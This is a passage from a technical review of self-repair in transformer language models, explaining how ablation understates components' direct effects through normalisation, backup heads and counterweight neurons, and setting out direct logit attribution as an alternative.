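Redundancy gives the same three zeros. Suppose A and another component, A′, each write a flag into the residual stream. The flag is orthogonal to $d$, so it doesn't affect the metric directly, but a later component, C, adds 4 to the metric if it finds at least one flag. The rest of the network adds 1. Zeroing A alone leaves the metric at 5, because A′ still supplies a flag and C still adds 4. Zeroing both A and A′ lowers the metric to 1.

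This is redundancy rather than compensation as defined here, because the network already had a second copy of the information and no later component changed its output when A was removed. Measuring both the direct and total effects distinguishes this kind of redundancy from the two toy models, where the direct effect was 4, but it doesn't distinguish a redundant component from one that does nothing. To tell those apart, the researcher has to remove components together.

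A total effect near zero is therefore consistent with at least four situations: the component contributes nothing to the metric, another component already supplies the same information, a backup component becomes active when this one is ablated, or another component cancels nearly all of what this one writes. Zero-ablation alone can't distinguish these cases, but measuring the direct effect narrows them down.

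Compensation is a net figure, so it can miss backup behavior. Suppose component A writes 2 units directly, a later component writes 2 more because it reads A, and another writes 2 only when A is missing. Zeroing A removes 4 units and brings back 2, so the total effect is 2. The direct effect is also 2, so the compensation is zero, even though a backup replaced 2 units. Compensation can also be negative for the same reason. The duplicate token heads in the IOI task have a total effect but no direct effect, so subtracting the total from the direct effect gives a negative number.

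### Whole layers in Chinchilla 7B

McGrath and colleagues made the first large measurement of both effects in 2023. They used a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter model of the Chinchilla family and 1,209 prompts from Counterfact, a collection of factual statements such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". The metric was the logit of the model's top prediction minus the average logit over the vocabulary. They calculated the direct effect of every attention layer and every MLP at the last position. To get the total effect, they replaced the layer's output at that position with its output on each of 15 other prompts and averaged the results.

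They expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, because ablating a layer removes what that layer writes and might also break later layers that depend on it. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller, and the two measures were only weakly correlated except in the late layers.

To find out why ablating a layer did less damage than expected, "The Hydra Effect: Emergent Self-repair in Language Model Computations" compared each later layer's contribution before and after an ablation. In its main example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more to the top prediction than in the intact network, while the other later attention layers barely changed. The paper named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when one was cut off. Several later MLPs had also been pushing the top prediction down, and they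 did so less after the ablation.

The MLPs fit the counterweight, but layer 20's larger contribution doesn't establish that it is a switching backup. A layer that writes 5 minus 0.75 times A contributes 2 in the clean run and 5 once A is removed, even though it responds to A in the same proportion as the counterweight in the toy model. Only testing layer 18 at intermediate settings could distinguish a switch from this proportional response.

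McGrath and colleagues called their first examples largely anecdotal, then ablated every layer on all 1,209 prompts. For each ablation, they summed the changes in all later layers' direct effects. They then fitted a line relating this sum to the ablated layer's direct effect. The slope is the share of the loss that later layers restored. It was below one for every attention layer past layer 13, so compensation was incomplete. Compensation was strongest for the middle layers, where later layers restored about 70 percent of the loss. The line fit best at layer 23, where it explained 92 percent of the variance between prompts.

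The relation did not hold in the earliest and latest layers. Ablating an early layer had a large total effect, even though the layer had almost no direct effect, because so much of the later computation depended on it. The effect of ablating a very late layer was almost entirely direct, because few layers remained for it to influence.

A tight line with a slope of 0.7 could come from a counterweight with a coefficient of 0.7 or from a backup that always supplies 70 percent of the missing amount. The regression compares prompts on which the layer writes more or less, but each ablation removes the layer's entire output, so the regression has the same limitation as the single deletion in the toy models. It does establish that, for a middle attention layer in this model, ablation understated the layer's own contribution roughly threefold.

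### Single heads on ordinary text

Removing an entire attention layer is a drastic change, and factual prompts are a narrow sample of a model's inputs. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) therefore ablated one head at a time on The Pile, the broad text collection used to train the Pythia models, using a million tokens for Pythia-1B. They replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text and measured the change in the logit of the actual next token. They calculate compensation as this report does, up to signs. For example, if a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3.

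Many heads had a smaller total effect than direct effect, including heads in Pythia-1B's last layer, where only the final normalisation can respond. Most heads do little on most tokens, so to compare models, Rushing and Nanda kept only the 2 percent of tokens on which each head had its largest direct effect. Compensation appeared in the later layers of models from several families and sizes, though the amount varied considerably between heads. Averaged over text, a small but noticeable loss remained.

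In Pythia-410M, the amount of compensation varied widely from one token to the next, even for two heads that later components compensated for on average. On some tokens the compensation was far smaller than the head's direct effect. On others it was larger, so the model gave the right token a higher logit without the head than with it. Another head, number 14 in layer 20, often had a substantial direct effect, but that effect didn't predict how much the logit would change. Rushing and Nanda had thought the weak correlations in Chinchilla might result from ablating whole layers. The correlations were also weak for single heads, and they concluded that compensation was unlikely to follow simple rules.

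Averaging each token's compensation as a percentage of its direct effect can be misleading, because the direct effect is close to zero on most tokens. A head with a direct effect of 0.01 logits and a compensation of 0.2 scores 2,000 percent, and a few tokens like that dominate the average. Rushing and Nanda kept only the tokens with the largest direct effects and capped each percentage between 0 and 100, and they warn that both choices alter the result considerably. The cap also hides cases in which later layers overcompensate or increase the damage. Dividing the average compensation by the average direct effect, as Gupta and colleagues do, is a simpler way to avoid the problem, although it doesn't show how much compensation varies across tokens.

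Rushing and Nanda are not very concerned that compensation will mislead a search for the components behind a behaviour. Such a search mostly has to separate important components from unimportant ones, and the important ones tend to have such large effects that they still stand out when a fraction of the effect goes unmeasured. They add that borderline components could be misclassified, and that compensation might be complete on some narrow tasks.

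### Complete compensation on a narrow task

IOI is such a task, at least in smaller models. Gupta and colleagues studied retrieval heads, which attend to the right name and raise its logit. In GPT-2 XL, zeroing the ten strongest produced 0.97 logits of compensation. They then zeroed larger and larger sets. The heads in the largest sets had supplied more than the entire logit gap between the two names, yet without them the model still gave the right name a higher logit on average.

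The experiment removed about 0.8 logits of direct contribution from each of six Pythia models by zeroing the top retrieval heads. Where zeroing the last head would have overshot the target, that head was scaled down instead. The heads were chosen on one set of 1,000 prompts, and the measurements were taken on 2,000 new ones. The last two columns of the table are derived from the first two.

| Model | Direct effect (logits) | Total effect (logits) | Compensation (logits) | Share restored |
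|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.797 | −0.067 | 0.864 | 108% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.795 | −0.226 | 1.021 | 128% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.756 | −0.027 | 0.783 | 104% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.888 | 0.476 | 0.412 | 46% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.829 | 0.561 | 0.268 | 32% |
| Pythia-12B | 0.851 | 0.581 | 0.270 | 32% |

In the three smallest models, zero-ablating these heads slightly widened the gap. A researcher relying on that result would conclude that the heads did nothing for the right name, or even worked against it, when they were directly supplying nearly a fifth of the gap. Important components therefore don't always stand out under zero-ablation. In the three largest models, the same ablation would identify the right heads but still understate their direct contribution.

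Each row is a single trained model, and all the prompts follow IOI templates, so these results don't establish a general rule about model size. Still, the drop from full restoration to less than half is large.

The shares are also net figures, and Gupta and colleagues found sizeable reactions that these figures don't show. In Pythia-12B, the other attention heads' contributions changed by a net total of only 0.07 logits, excluding two name-suppressing heads that were counted separately. They then held the heads that had responded most helpfully at their clean outputs during the ablation, while the rest of the network ran normally. This raised the total effect by about 0.30 logits, so the helpful responses were worth much more than 0.07. Some of the difference comes from later computation that reads those heads, and some may come from other heads whose changes had the opposite effect. Gupta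 and colleagues leave open how much is due to each.

In Pythia-2.8B, holding both the helpful heads and the suppressing heads at their clean outputs gave a total effect of 1.770 logits, about twice the ablated heads' own contribution of 0.888. Freezing every later component and the normalisation would have given 0.888 by definition. The extra 0.88 must therefore come from parts of the network that were still free to react and, on balance, did harm. So even where the overall compensation is positive, the response to an ablation includes damage as well as repair.

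### Changes in later layers that may restore nothing

A later layer can react strongly to an ablation without bringing the metric back. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, measured the reactions themselves. They ran Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, on ten GSM8K problems, skipped one layer at a time, and compared what each later layer $l$ added to the residual stream with what it had added in the clean run:

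$$\frac{\lVert c_l - \bar{c}_l \rVert}{\lVert c_l \rVert}$$

Here $c_l$ is the layer's contribution in the clean run and $\bar{c}_l$ is its contribution after the skip. They took the largest value over all positions and problems because some layers might be needed only rarely.

Skipping a layer changed the contributions of later layers a lot if it was in the first half of the network and much less if it was in the second half, although the effect on the model's output was about the same. Csordás and colleagues infer that the later layers work largely independently of one another, each refining the prediction for the current token. Skipping second-half layers only at earlier positions had little effect on later positions, except for a few layers near the top.

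Weak reactions in the second half of Llama suggest that total and direct effects are close there, which would make zero-ablation more trustworthy, but the ratio can't confirm this because it measures only the size of a change, not its direction. A large value could reflect repair, breakage, or a change that doesn't affect the metric. Later layers could also compensate when the ratio is small, because a slight change in the direction of a layer's output can matter if it lies along $d$, and many slight changes can add up. In Chinchilla 7B, the strongest compensation was at layer 23 of 32, which is in the second half. Determining whether the two models really differ would require measuring direct and total effects in Llama.

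Later layers also oppose earlier ones in an intact model. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the outputs of neighbouring layers, averaging over about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven families of open models, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, a layer's output tended to point partly against the previous layer's, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 (−1 means exactly opposite directions and 0 means no relation). Layers further apart did not oppose each other on average. When the researchers scaled one layer's output, the next layer's opposition changed roughly in proportion.

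The counterweight behaves this way. If the next layer routinely cancels part of what a layer writes, deleting the layer also removes that cancellation, so the total effect will be smaller than the direct effect. However, the cosine covers the whole output vector, and the opposition may lie mostly in directions that don't affect the metric. This cancellation also can't be the only source of compensation, because GPT-2 XL compensated for its lost retrieval heads even though Patrawala and colleagues didn't find the pattern in GPT-2 models.

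### Tabular models: recovery without a reaction

Work on tabular foundation models shows how easily redundancy can be mistaken for compensation. These models are transformers that read a table of labelled examples and predict the labels of further rows without retraining. In *Is One Layer Enough?*, Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger (2026) skipped the layers of six such models one at a time and found that, apart from early layers, most could be skipped with little or no loss of performance.

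Balef and colleagues recognised that this might be either self-repair or redundancy, since they had looked only at the final output. To tell which, they trained a separate decoder for each layer to turn that layer's intermediate state into predictions, then measured performance at each layer after a skip. Performance often fell right after the skipped layer and then returned to its usual level. They interpreted this drop and recovery as self-repair, which they found after every layer except the first. It was clearest in the middle and later layers, especially in the model TabPFN(v2).

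However, the curve can recover even when later layers don't react to the missing one. Suppose three layers each add 2 to the margin between the right and wrong label, and the performance score is perfect once the margin reaches 4. The margin goes 2, 4, 6 in the clean run and 2, 2, 4 if the researcher skips the second layer. The score is then below its clean level after the skipped layer and perfect again at the end, even though the third layer adds 2 in both runs. In terms of the margin, the direct and total effects are both 2, so the compensation is zero.

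An experiment from August 2026 measured both effects in four tabular models on 15 binary classification datasets. The metric was the margin between the right label's logit and the wrong one's, which, unlike a performance score, has no ceiling. The experiment replaced each layer's output with a value computed from other inputs. It sorted every combination of dataset and layer into three groups: redundant (both effects close to zero), repaired (a clear direct effect but almost no total effect), and everything else.

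| Model | Repaired | Redundant | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabFM | 2% | 78% | 20% |
| Mitra | 2% | 44% | 54% |
| TabICL | 0% | 41% | 59% |
| LimiX-2M | 11% | 16% | 73% |

Redundancy was more common than repair in all four models, and far more common in three of them. The "repaired" group contains only nearly complete compensation, so the other groups could include partial compensation. But few combinations in any model had a total effect clearly below the direct effect. No layer showed the tight relation between direct effect and compensation that McGrath and colleagues had found in Chinchilla. The best fit was in TabICL, where a line explained 58 percent of the variance, but its slope had the opposite sign.

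This result weakens the case for reading the recovery curves as self-repair, at least for LimiX-2M and TabICL, the two models that both studies cover. The question remains open for TabPFN(v2), where the recovery was most striking, because the later experiment left that family out. The result also doesn't explain why so many layers have no measurable effect of either kind. They may do nothing, or they may carry information that other layers also supply. Skipping several of them at once would help distinguish these possibilities.

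## Why later layers compensate

Part of the compensation after an ablation comes from normalisation rather than from any attention head or MLP. The clearest cases are in the last layer of Pythia-160M. In the Pythia models, a layer's heads and its MLP read the same input, so only the final normalisation can compensate for zeroing a last-layer head. When Rushing and Nanda zeroed one of these heads, the logit of the correct token sometimes rose, even on tokens where the head had been raising it.

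### The final normalisation

Apart from a constant, the metric is $\langle d, r\rangle/\sigma$, where $r$ is the final residual stream. If the metric is a single logit, $d$ is that token's unembedding vector. Suppose a researcher zeroes component $c$ and no later head or MLP changes its output. The stream becomes $r - o_c$, the divisor becomes $\sigma'$, and the new metric is

$$m' = \frac{\langle d,\ r - o_c\rangle}{\sigma'} = \frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}\,(m - \mathrm{DE}_c)$$

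Subtracting the clean metric gives Rushing and Nanda's formula, here for the case of zeroing:

$$m' - m = \Big(\frac{\sigma}{\sigma'} - 1\Big)\,m \;-\; \frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}\,\mathrm{DE}_c$$

The first term rescales the logit that the model already had. The second removes what the component wrote, also rescaled. Since compensation is the direct effect minus the total effect, it comes to

$$\mathrm{Comp}_c = \Big(\frac{\sigma}{\sigma'} - 1\Big)(m - \mathrm{DE}_c)$$

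If zeroing a head shrinks the divisor $\sigma$, the normalisation scales up the contributions of everything else in the stream. Suppose a head supplies 0.5 of a logit of 15. If zeroing it shrinks $\sigma$ by 2 percent, the rescaling raises the logit by 0.30, which offsets more than half of the loss. If $\sigma$ shrinks by 5 percent, the rescaling adds 0.76 and the logit ends higher than it started. A 5 percent change is realistic, because zeroing one last-layer head in Pythia-160M shortened the residual stream by about that much. The distortion is smaller when the metric is a gap between two logits. If the head supplies 0.5 of a gap of 3.5, a 2 percent shrinkage adds back only 0.06.

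The divisor is proportional to the length of the stream, and the length usually falls because

$$\lVert r - o_c\rVert^2 = \lVert r\rVert^2 - \lVert o_c\rVert^2 - 2\,\langle r - o_c,\ o_c\rangle$$

Zeroing always removes $\lVert o_c\rVert^2$ from the stream's squared length, so the stream gets shorter unless the rest of it points strongly against the component's output. Substituting an average or a resampled output adds back a vector whose length offsets some of the loss. Rushing and Nanda point to the last term. On tokens where a head has a large direct effect, other components are probably pushing toward the same token, so the head's output aligns with the rest of the stream.

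Zero-ablating one head in Pythia-160M shrank the divisor on every token in the 2 percent where the head's direct effect was largest. Mean ablation shrank it on 98.75 percent of these tokens, and resample ablation on 90.66 percent. For one head in GPT-2 small, however, all three ablations shifted the divisor by similar amounts.

Across several models, Rushing and Nanda estimate that the normalisation restores around 30 percent of a head's direct effect, even when the head's output is replaced with a resampled one instead of zeros. They treat this as only a rough indication. Each token's percentage is capped, so an average of 30 percent could also mean that the normalisation restored more than the head had supplied on 30 percent of tokens. To keep this effect out of an ablation, they recommend freezing the normalisation or not replacing outputs with zeros.

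### Attention that moves to another position

An attention head gives each position a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to one. Lowering one weight therefore raises the others. *GIM* (Edin, Csordás and colleagues, 2025) shows how this can hide an important score. In its example, a head gives three positions weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0. Their values are 1, 1 and 0, so the head's output is 1. Removing the first position's score moves all the weight to the second, whose value is also 1, so the output doesn't change. The output falls to 0 only when both scores are removed.

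Gradients miss these scores too. Write $a_j$ for the score of position $j$, $s_j$ for its weight, and $g_j$ for how much the model's output logit $z$ would change per unit of weight on that position. Then

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial a_j} = s_j\Big(g_j - \sum_k s_k\, g_k\Big)$$

The bracket is the difference between position $j$'s contribution and the weighted average over all positions. If every position with appreciable weight contributes equally, each contribution equals the average and the gradient is zero. In the example, $g_1$, $g_2$ and the average are all 1. If the second value were 0, the average would be 0.5 and the first score would have a gradient of 0.25. A score can therefore look least important when the model has a second copy of the information that score selects. Edin and colleagues modify the gradient calculation to correct for this.

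The effect also occurs in practice, in a test of Llama-3.2 1B on a fact-checking dataset. The test used only cases in which several positions contributed substantially to the output. Removing the two largest scores together consistently had a larger effect than the sum of the effects of removing each one separately. This was measured at the attention head itself, which excluded reactions elsewhere in the network. Because of how the cases were selected, the result doesn't show how common the effect is across all heads.

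Standard zero-ablation of a head doesn't affect the head's own softmax, because it zeroes the head's output after the attention weights have been applied. But ablating an earlier component can change a later head's softmax if the component's output helps set that head's attention scores. Suppose such a component writes nothing in the metric's direction, and the later head gets the same information from another source when the component is ablated. The component's direct and total effects are then both zero, so this is redundancy rather than compensation.

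### Neurons and heads that subtract

In other cases, later components do change what they write. After an ablation in Chinchilla 7B, for example, late MLPs pushed the top prediction down less. McGrath and colleagues call this downward push erasure. They found that after ablations at layer 23, where the response followed the lost direct effect most closely, almost all of the response came from MLPs subtracting less. After ablations in earlier layers, changes in later attention layers made up much more of the response.

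To find the individual neurons responsible for compensating, Rushing and Nanda ablated a head just before the final MLP of Pythia-160M and, for each token, identified the neuron in that MLP that restored the most. In most cases, this neuron lowered the correct token's logit in the clean run and lowered it less after the ablation. The MLP as a whole almost always raised that logit, so treating it as a single component would have hidden the neuron's negative contribution.

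A few neurons can account for much of the compensation. After one late head in Llama-7B was ablated, the most helpful of the 11,008 neurons in the final MLP restored at least 10 percent of the head's direct effect in over 40 percent of cases. But the neurons that compensate differ from prompt to prompt. In Pythia-160M, no single neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16 percent of the tokens examined. Rushing and Nanda also estimate that about 40 percent of the final layer's neurons changed slightly, and that these changes largely cancelled out. At least for the heads they studied, there is no fixed set of neurons to freeze to prevent compensation.

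Attention heads can subtract as well. McDougall and colleagues studied head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 small, which lowers the logit of whatever token the model is currently predicting, an effect they call copy suppression. In the IOI task, the name mover heads copy "Mary" to the end of the sentence. If a researcher ablates them, the model predicts "Mary" less strongly, so the suppressing head lowers its logit by less. Part of the lost logit therefore seems to come back, although no other head has started copying the name.

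### Layers that reverse their neighbours

The opposition between neighbouring layers that Patrawala and colleagues found in ordinary runs could be a larger version of the same thing. Of the seven model families, only GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi lacked it. Two layers could also oppose each other without either responding to the other, if both were responding to something earlier in the stream. To rule this out, Patrawala and colleagues changed only how much of the first layer's output the second one read. If $x$ is the stream before the first layer and $a$ is that layer's output, they fed the second layer

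$$x + (1+\alpha)\,a$$

with $\alpha$ running from −1 (the first layer's output removed) to 1 (doubled). The opposition rose and fell with $\alpha$, so the second layer must be responding to the first, or at least to something that the first one adds.

When $a$ was removed, the second layer often wrote in the direction of $a$, especially early in the network. Patrawala and colleagues note that this resembles earlier findings on self-repair, but a layer that follows the same rule with or without $a$ could also produce it. Suppose the rest of the stream always leads the second layer to write a fixed amount along $a$, and the layer subtracts a share of whatever the first layer wrote. In the ordinary run, the subtraction is larger than the fixed amount, so the two layers oppose each other. When the first layer's output is removed, there is nothing to subtract, and the fixed amount that remains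 looks like a repair.

When neighbouring layers oppose each other, the second cancels some parts of the first one's output and amplifies others. Patrawala and colleagues approximated the second layer as a linear map around its actual input and calculated how it would respond to small changes in the fifty directions where the first layer's output was largest. Where the layers opposed each other, the responses clustered around −1, which cancels the change completely, and around +0.5, which adds half as much again. Where they didn't, most responses were near zero. These fifty directions held only a little over 15 percent of the variance in the first layer's output, so the second layer could respond differently to the rest.

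Patrawala and colleagues suggest that a layer writes several candidate features and the next layer, which has more context, removes those that don't fit. They haven't tested this directly. They also considered a simpler explanation based on normalisation, but the evidence is against it. Most models normalise the input to each block, so a block has no information about the length of the residual stream vector and might write too much, leaving the next block to correct it. However, the reversal persisted in Gemma 2 and OLMo 2, which place their normalisation differently, and a general correction for length wouldn't be so selective.

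Models learn this pattern during pretraining. In OLMo 7B, it was absent 5 percent of the way through, had appeared by 21 percent, and then grew stronger.

### Recruited by the damage or already there

It is unclear why a network would learn to compensate for losses that don't occur in normal use. Wang and colleagues, who first saw backup heads in GPT-2 small, suspected dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Dropout can't be the general explanation, because Chinchilla 7B also compensated, and McGrath and colleagues had trained it without dropout. They conjecture that training updates may occasionally break a component by accident, which would favour networks that can cope. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that dropout plays almost the opposite role in their own results. It may stop neighbouring layers from reversing each other in GPT-2 and Phi, which both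 include it after their attention and MLP blocks.

Rushing and Nanda favour the iterative inference hypothesis for some heads. On this view, each layer refines an estimate of the answer held in the residual stream. Several heads can perform the same task, such as copying a name. The first to do so also writes a signal that the task is done, which suppresses the later ones. Ablating the first head removes that signal, so a later head performs the task instead.

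Rushing and Nanda have some evidence for this hypothesis. GPT-2 small's backup heads also copy names in ordinary text, so they don't act only as replacements for ablated heads. When given the stream that the name movers normally read, the backup heads began copying names. In GPT-2 Medium, feeding one head's output back into its input made the head write less. The hypothesis can't cover every head, though. Rushing and Nanda report anecdotally that induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, don't seem to have replacements.

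Ahmad and colleagues argue that the later component always opposes the earlier one in a fixed proportion, and that deleting the earlier one just removes that opposition, so nothing needs to be recruited. As the two small models showed, a single deletion can't distinguish the two accounts, so Ahmad and colleagues varied the earlier signal in steps.

### The dose axis

Ahmad and colleagues asked four instruction-tuned models, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, whether statements were true or false. The metric was the gap between the logits for the right verdict and the wrong one. Each statement $x$ had a partner $x'$ with the opposite verdict. In each model, swapping the activations of one or two MLP neurons for the partner's values removed between 53 and 57 percent of the metric, summed over both statements. They call these neurons the core.

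Let a core neuron have the activation $a(x)$ on one statement and $a(x')$ on the other. With the midpoint $\mu$ and the difference $\Delta = a(x') - a(x)$, they set the neuron to

$$a(\lambda) = \mu - \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\Delta$$

and call $\lambda$ the dose. At $\lambda = 1$ the neuron keeps its clean value. At $\lambda = -1$ it takes the partner's value, so its signal is fully inverted. At $\lambda = 0$ it sits halfway and doesn't distinguish the two statements.

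Zero-ablation corresponds to a dose of $2\mu/\Delta$, which depends on the pair. Suppose a neuron's value is 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one. On the true statement, zeroing it is a dose of −2, because 0 is even further toward "false" than the false statement's own value. On the false statement, zeroing it is a dose of +2, which strengthens the signal the researcher meant to remove. If the values had been 2 and −2, zeroing would have removed the difference exactly. Zeroing the neuron across a dataset mixes all these cases.

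Mean ablation and resampling, the other common replacements, don't control the size of the change either. Mean ablation is neutral on average if the dataset is balanced, but it can overshoot badly on pairs with a small difference. In the IOI task, replacing one name mover's output with its mean put 40 percent of prompt pairs outside the range between the two natural values, compared with 8 percent for another name mover. Resampling changes little if the new value comes from a statement with the same verdict, but inverts the signal if it comes from one with the opposite verdict.

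Ahmad and colleagues then measured how 81 later components contributed to the verdict at each dose. Most were single MLP neurons, and the others were small parts of attention heads, apart from one direction in an MLP's output. To measure a component's contribution, they replaced its activation with its value on the partner statement, where they had set the core to the mirror-image dose, and recorded how far the metric fell. This is a total effect, so it includes anything that later layers do with the component's output. They fitted a line to each component:

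$$E_k(\lambda) = b_k + \gamma_k\,\lambda$$

The baseline $b_k$ is what the component contributes independently of the core's signal, and it can differ between true and false statements. The slope $\gamma_k$ measures how the component responds to the core. If the slope is negative, the component works against the core and counts as a counterweight. If it is positive, the component passes the core's signal on.

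Of the 81 components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. One neuron in Gemma lowered the metric by 1.42 logits on true statements in the clean run but raised it by 0.47 after a full swap. The neuron counteracted the core in both runs. After the swap, the core pushed the metric toward the wrong verdict, so the neuron's opposing effect pushed it toward the right one.

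The test behind the count of 68 checks whether a slope exists, not whether the response is straight. Better evidence for a roughly linear response comes from the two intermediate doses that Ahmad and colleagues held back. Lines fitted to the other three doses explained between 65 and 91 percent of the variance there, depending on the model. A curve fitted to the same three doses had about a sixth of the lines' squared error, so the responses do bend slightly. Because the held-back doses lay between the fitted ones, predicting them shows that the response is smooth but can't establish that it is a straight line. Most responses level off beyond a full inversion. Still, a sharp switch within the tested range would have been hard to miss.

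Two other results suggest that the opposition exists before any damage. The base models, before instruction tuning, contain counterweights that respond in the same way. Also, the more closely a component's input weights align with the core's output vector, the larger its slope tends to be, with rank correlations from 0.55 to 0.82. However, the alignment predicts a component's contribution in the clean run about as well, so the relationship may not be specific to the slope.

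These results come from one task and one answer position, and Ahmad and colleagues chose the components because their outputs promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity. The proportion of counterweights could be very different elsewhere. As a check, they ran the experiment on GPT-2 small's IOI circuit, using two name movers as the core and swapping the two names between paired prompts. Ten heads of the published circuit come late enough to read the core's output. Seven of them followed the law in a test that this time included a check for curvature, and all seven were counterweights. Wang and colleagues had classed five of the seven as backups.

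The copy-suppression head had the steepest slope, at −0.89. The steepest slope among the backup heads was −0.13, and two other backups barely responded. The remaining head, which also suppresses names, had a curved response that became straight when the researchers also held the copy-suppression head at its swapped value.

These results are strong evidence for standing opposition, but they don't rule out recruited backup. Swapping the names changes which name a name mover copies, but preserves whatever the head's outputs on the two prompts have in common. If Rushing and Nanda are right that such a head also writes a general signal that the job is done, swapping would preserve that signal and zeroing would remove it. A backup that switches on when the signal disappears would then show little or no slope in this experiment. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that their measure leaves out such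 shared signals, and that they can't rule out components that become active only after an ablation. The small slopes of the five backups also may not account for everything those heads do after an ablation.

### Why the estimates for normalisation differ

Ahmad and colleagues find that normalisation explains at most 4.5 percent of the changes they examined. This figure is not directly comparable with Rushing and Nanda's 30 percent, which measures how much of the ablated head's contribution to the right token's logit the normalisation restores. Most of that restoration comes from enlarging the rest of the logit. Ahmad and colleagues measured the change in one later component's contribution. They obtained each contribution by subtracting one run from another with the core at the same dose, and the divisors in the two runs differed by less than 1 percent, so any enlargement of the rest of the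 logit cancels out.

Deleting a component usually shortens the residual stream vector, whereas a swap inserts a vector of similar size and pushing the core past a full inversion inserts a larger one. At a full swap, the ratio $\sigma/\sigma'$ stayed between 0.99 and 1.08. Because this ratio is positive, multiplying by it can't turn a contribution of −1.42 into one of +0.47.

The 4.5 percent figure also rests on limited evidence. It is the largest share among three selected neurons in three models, with 50 statement pairs per model, and the researchers got it by pushing the core four times as far as a full swap. At a full swap, the largest share was 0.6 percent. Ahmad and colleagues say that their check doesn't carry over to deletions, where they too would freeze the divisor. Rushing and Nanda's warning still applies to zero-ablation.

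### How to divide the credit

The source's own contribution is the same whether the later component was recruited or was active all along. In both small models, component A's direct effect was 4. The two cases differ in what the total effect means and in how much credit to give the later component.

If a later component already opposes A in the intact model, the total effect reflects how that model really behaves. A writes 4, the later component writes −3 in response, and A's net effect is 1. A full account of the clean run attributes 4 to A and −3 to the later component. Reporting only the 1 as A's contribution combines the contributions of two components. Ignoring the −3 is also a mistake, because amplifying A would increase the opposition too.

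If the later component wrote nothing in the clean run, it contributed nothing to the original output, and a researcher can't discover its backup role from that run. The total effect of 0 then reflects how well the ablated model compensates, not how the intact model produced its answer.

The sign of a component's clean contribution isn't enough to tell which case applies. One attention-head component in Mistral had a negative slope but still raised the metric in the clean run, because its baseline was larger than the part that opposed the core. Weakening the earlier component in steps is a better test, provided the steps reach the value that the ablation would insert.

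Compensation through normalisation needs different treatment from compensation through softmax. When an ablation shrinks the final normalisation divisor, no component produces the resulting recovery in the logit, so none should get credit for it. When softmax shifts attention from an ablated position to another with the same information, both positions should get credit because both supplied that information in the clean run. Crediting a position only if removing it lowers the metric would give neither any credit, since each can compensate for the other.

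## Crediting a component with what it writes itself

An ablation score combines what a component wrote with how the rest of the network changed when the component was removed. A researcher can separate the two by leaving the network intact and measuring each component's contribution in the run that produced the output.

### Six requirements

Boundary-respecting attribution has six requirements:

1. It takes each output at the component boundary, where the output is still separable. Once a shared projection or normalisation has mixed several outputs, no part of the result belongs to one component.
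2. It measures the output in the unaltered run. An ablation can switch on a backup that was idle before, and the question is how the model produced the output it did.
3. It charges later reactions to the components that react. Otherwise one component gets the credit or blame for another's response.
4. Its shares add up to the metric. A shortfall or an excess means that it has missed something or counted it twice.
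5. It states its reference point. A contribution is a difference from some alternative, such as zeros or the component's average output.
6. It reports interactions separately. If the effect of one component depends on another, a single share for each can't also describe what happens when either or both are missing.

Ablation scores generally don't add up to the metric. In the earlier model with a counterweight, the metric is 5, but zeroing A, B and the rest of the network one at a time lowers it by 1, −3 and 4, which total 2. In the model with a switching backup, the three drops are 0, 0 and 1. What the components write does add up to 5 in both models, as 4 − 3 + 4 in the first and 4 + 0 + 1 in the second.

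Checking the sum also shows when outputs have been read at the wrong point, such as before the normalisation that Gemma 2 applies to each block's output. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) reports a median relative error of 0.94 when the residual stream is rebuilt from outputs read before this normalisation, and an error of less than one part in ten million when they are read after it. Layer names in the code can mislead, because `post_attention_layernorm` normalises the attention output in Gemma 2 but the input to the MLP in Llama and Qwen.

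Gemma 3 has the same arrangement. To credit single heads in it, *Circuit Condensation* (2026) computes the scale from the complete attention output and applies it to each head's part. Across the eight models in that study, the parts matched the whole block to within 6 × 10⁻⁷.

The reference point can decide whether a head gets any credit. In *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023) prompted GPT-2 small with text of the form "The organization estimates that 40-", which it continued with a number 88.1 percent of the time. Replacing the output of head 6 in layer 5 with its output on a prompt whose number they had garbled with noise lowered the rate to 82.5 percent. When the replacement came from a prompt with a different number, the rate was 88.0 percent. They suspect that the head helps the model recognise that the token is a number. If so,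 the head should get credit only when the reference is not a number.

*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, takes replacement values from alternative prompts so that they are values the component can produce. This requirement matters less for a method that uses only the clean run, because the reference value is then only a baseline to measure from.

### Direct logit attribution

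The simplest method that meets most of the requirements is direct logit attribution, which projects each component's output onto the direction of the metric. For the gap between "Mary" and "John", it works as follows:

1. Run the model on the prompt without changing anything. At the last position, store the embedding, every component's output $o_c$ and the divisor $\sigma$ of the final normalisation.
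2. Subtract the unembedding vector of "John" from that of "Mary", and multiply each entry by the learned factor that the final normalisation applies to it. For GPT-2, also subtract the mean of the resulting entries. This gives the direction $d$.
3. Compute each component's share, $\langle d, o_c\rangle/\sigma$.
4. Add the shares to the embedding's entry and the constants from the biases. The total should equal the metric up to rounding.

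The subtraction in the second step accounts for GPT-2's normalisation, which subtracts the mean of the stream's entries before dividing. Subtracting the mean from $d$ instead gives the same dot product. If the metric is a single logit, a researcher can also subtract the vocabulary's average unembedding vector, as Chen and colleagues do. The shares then measure how much a component raises the token's logit relative to the average logit, so a component gets no credit for raising all logits equally.

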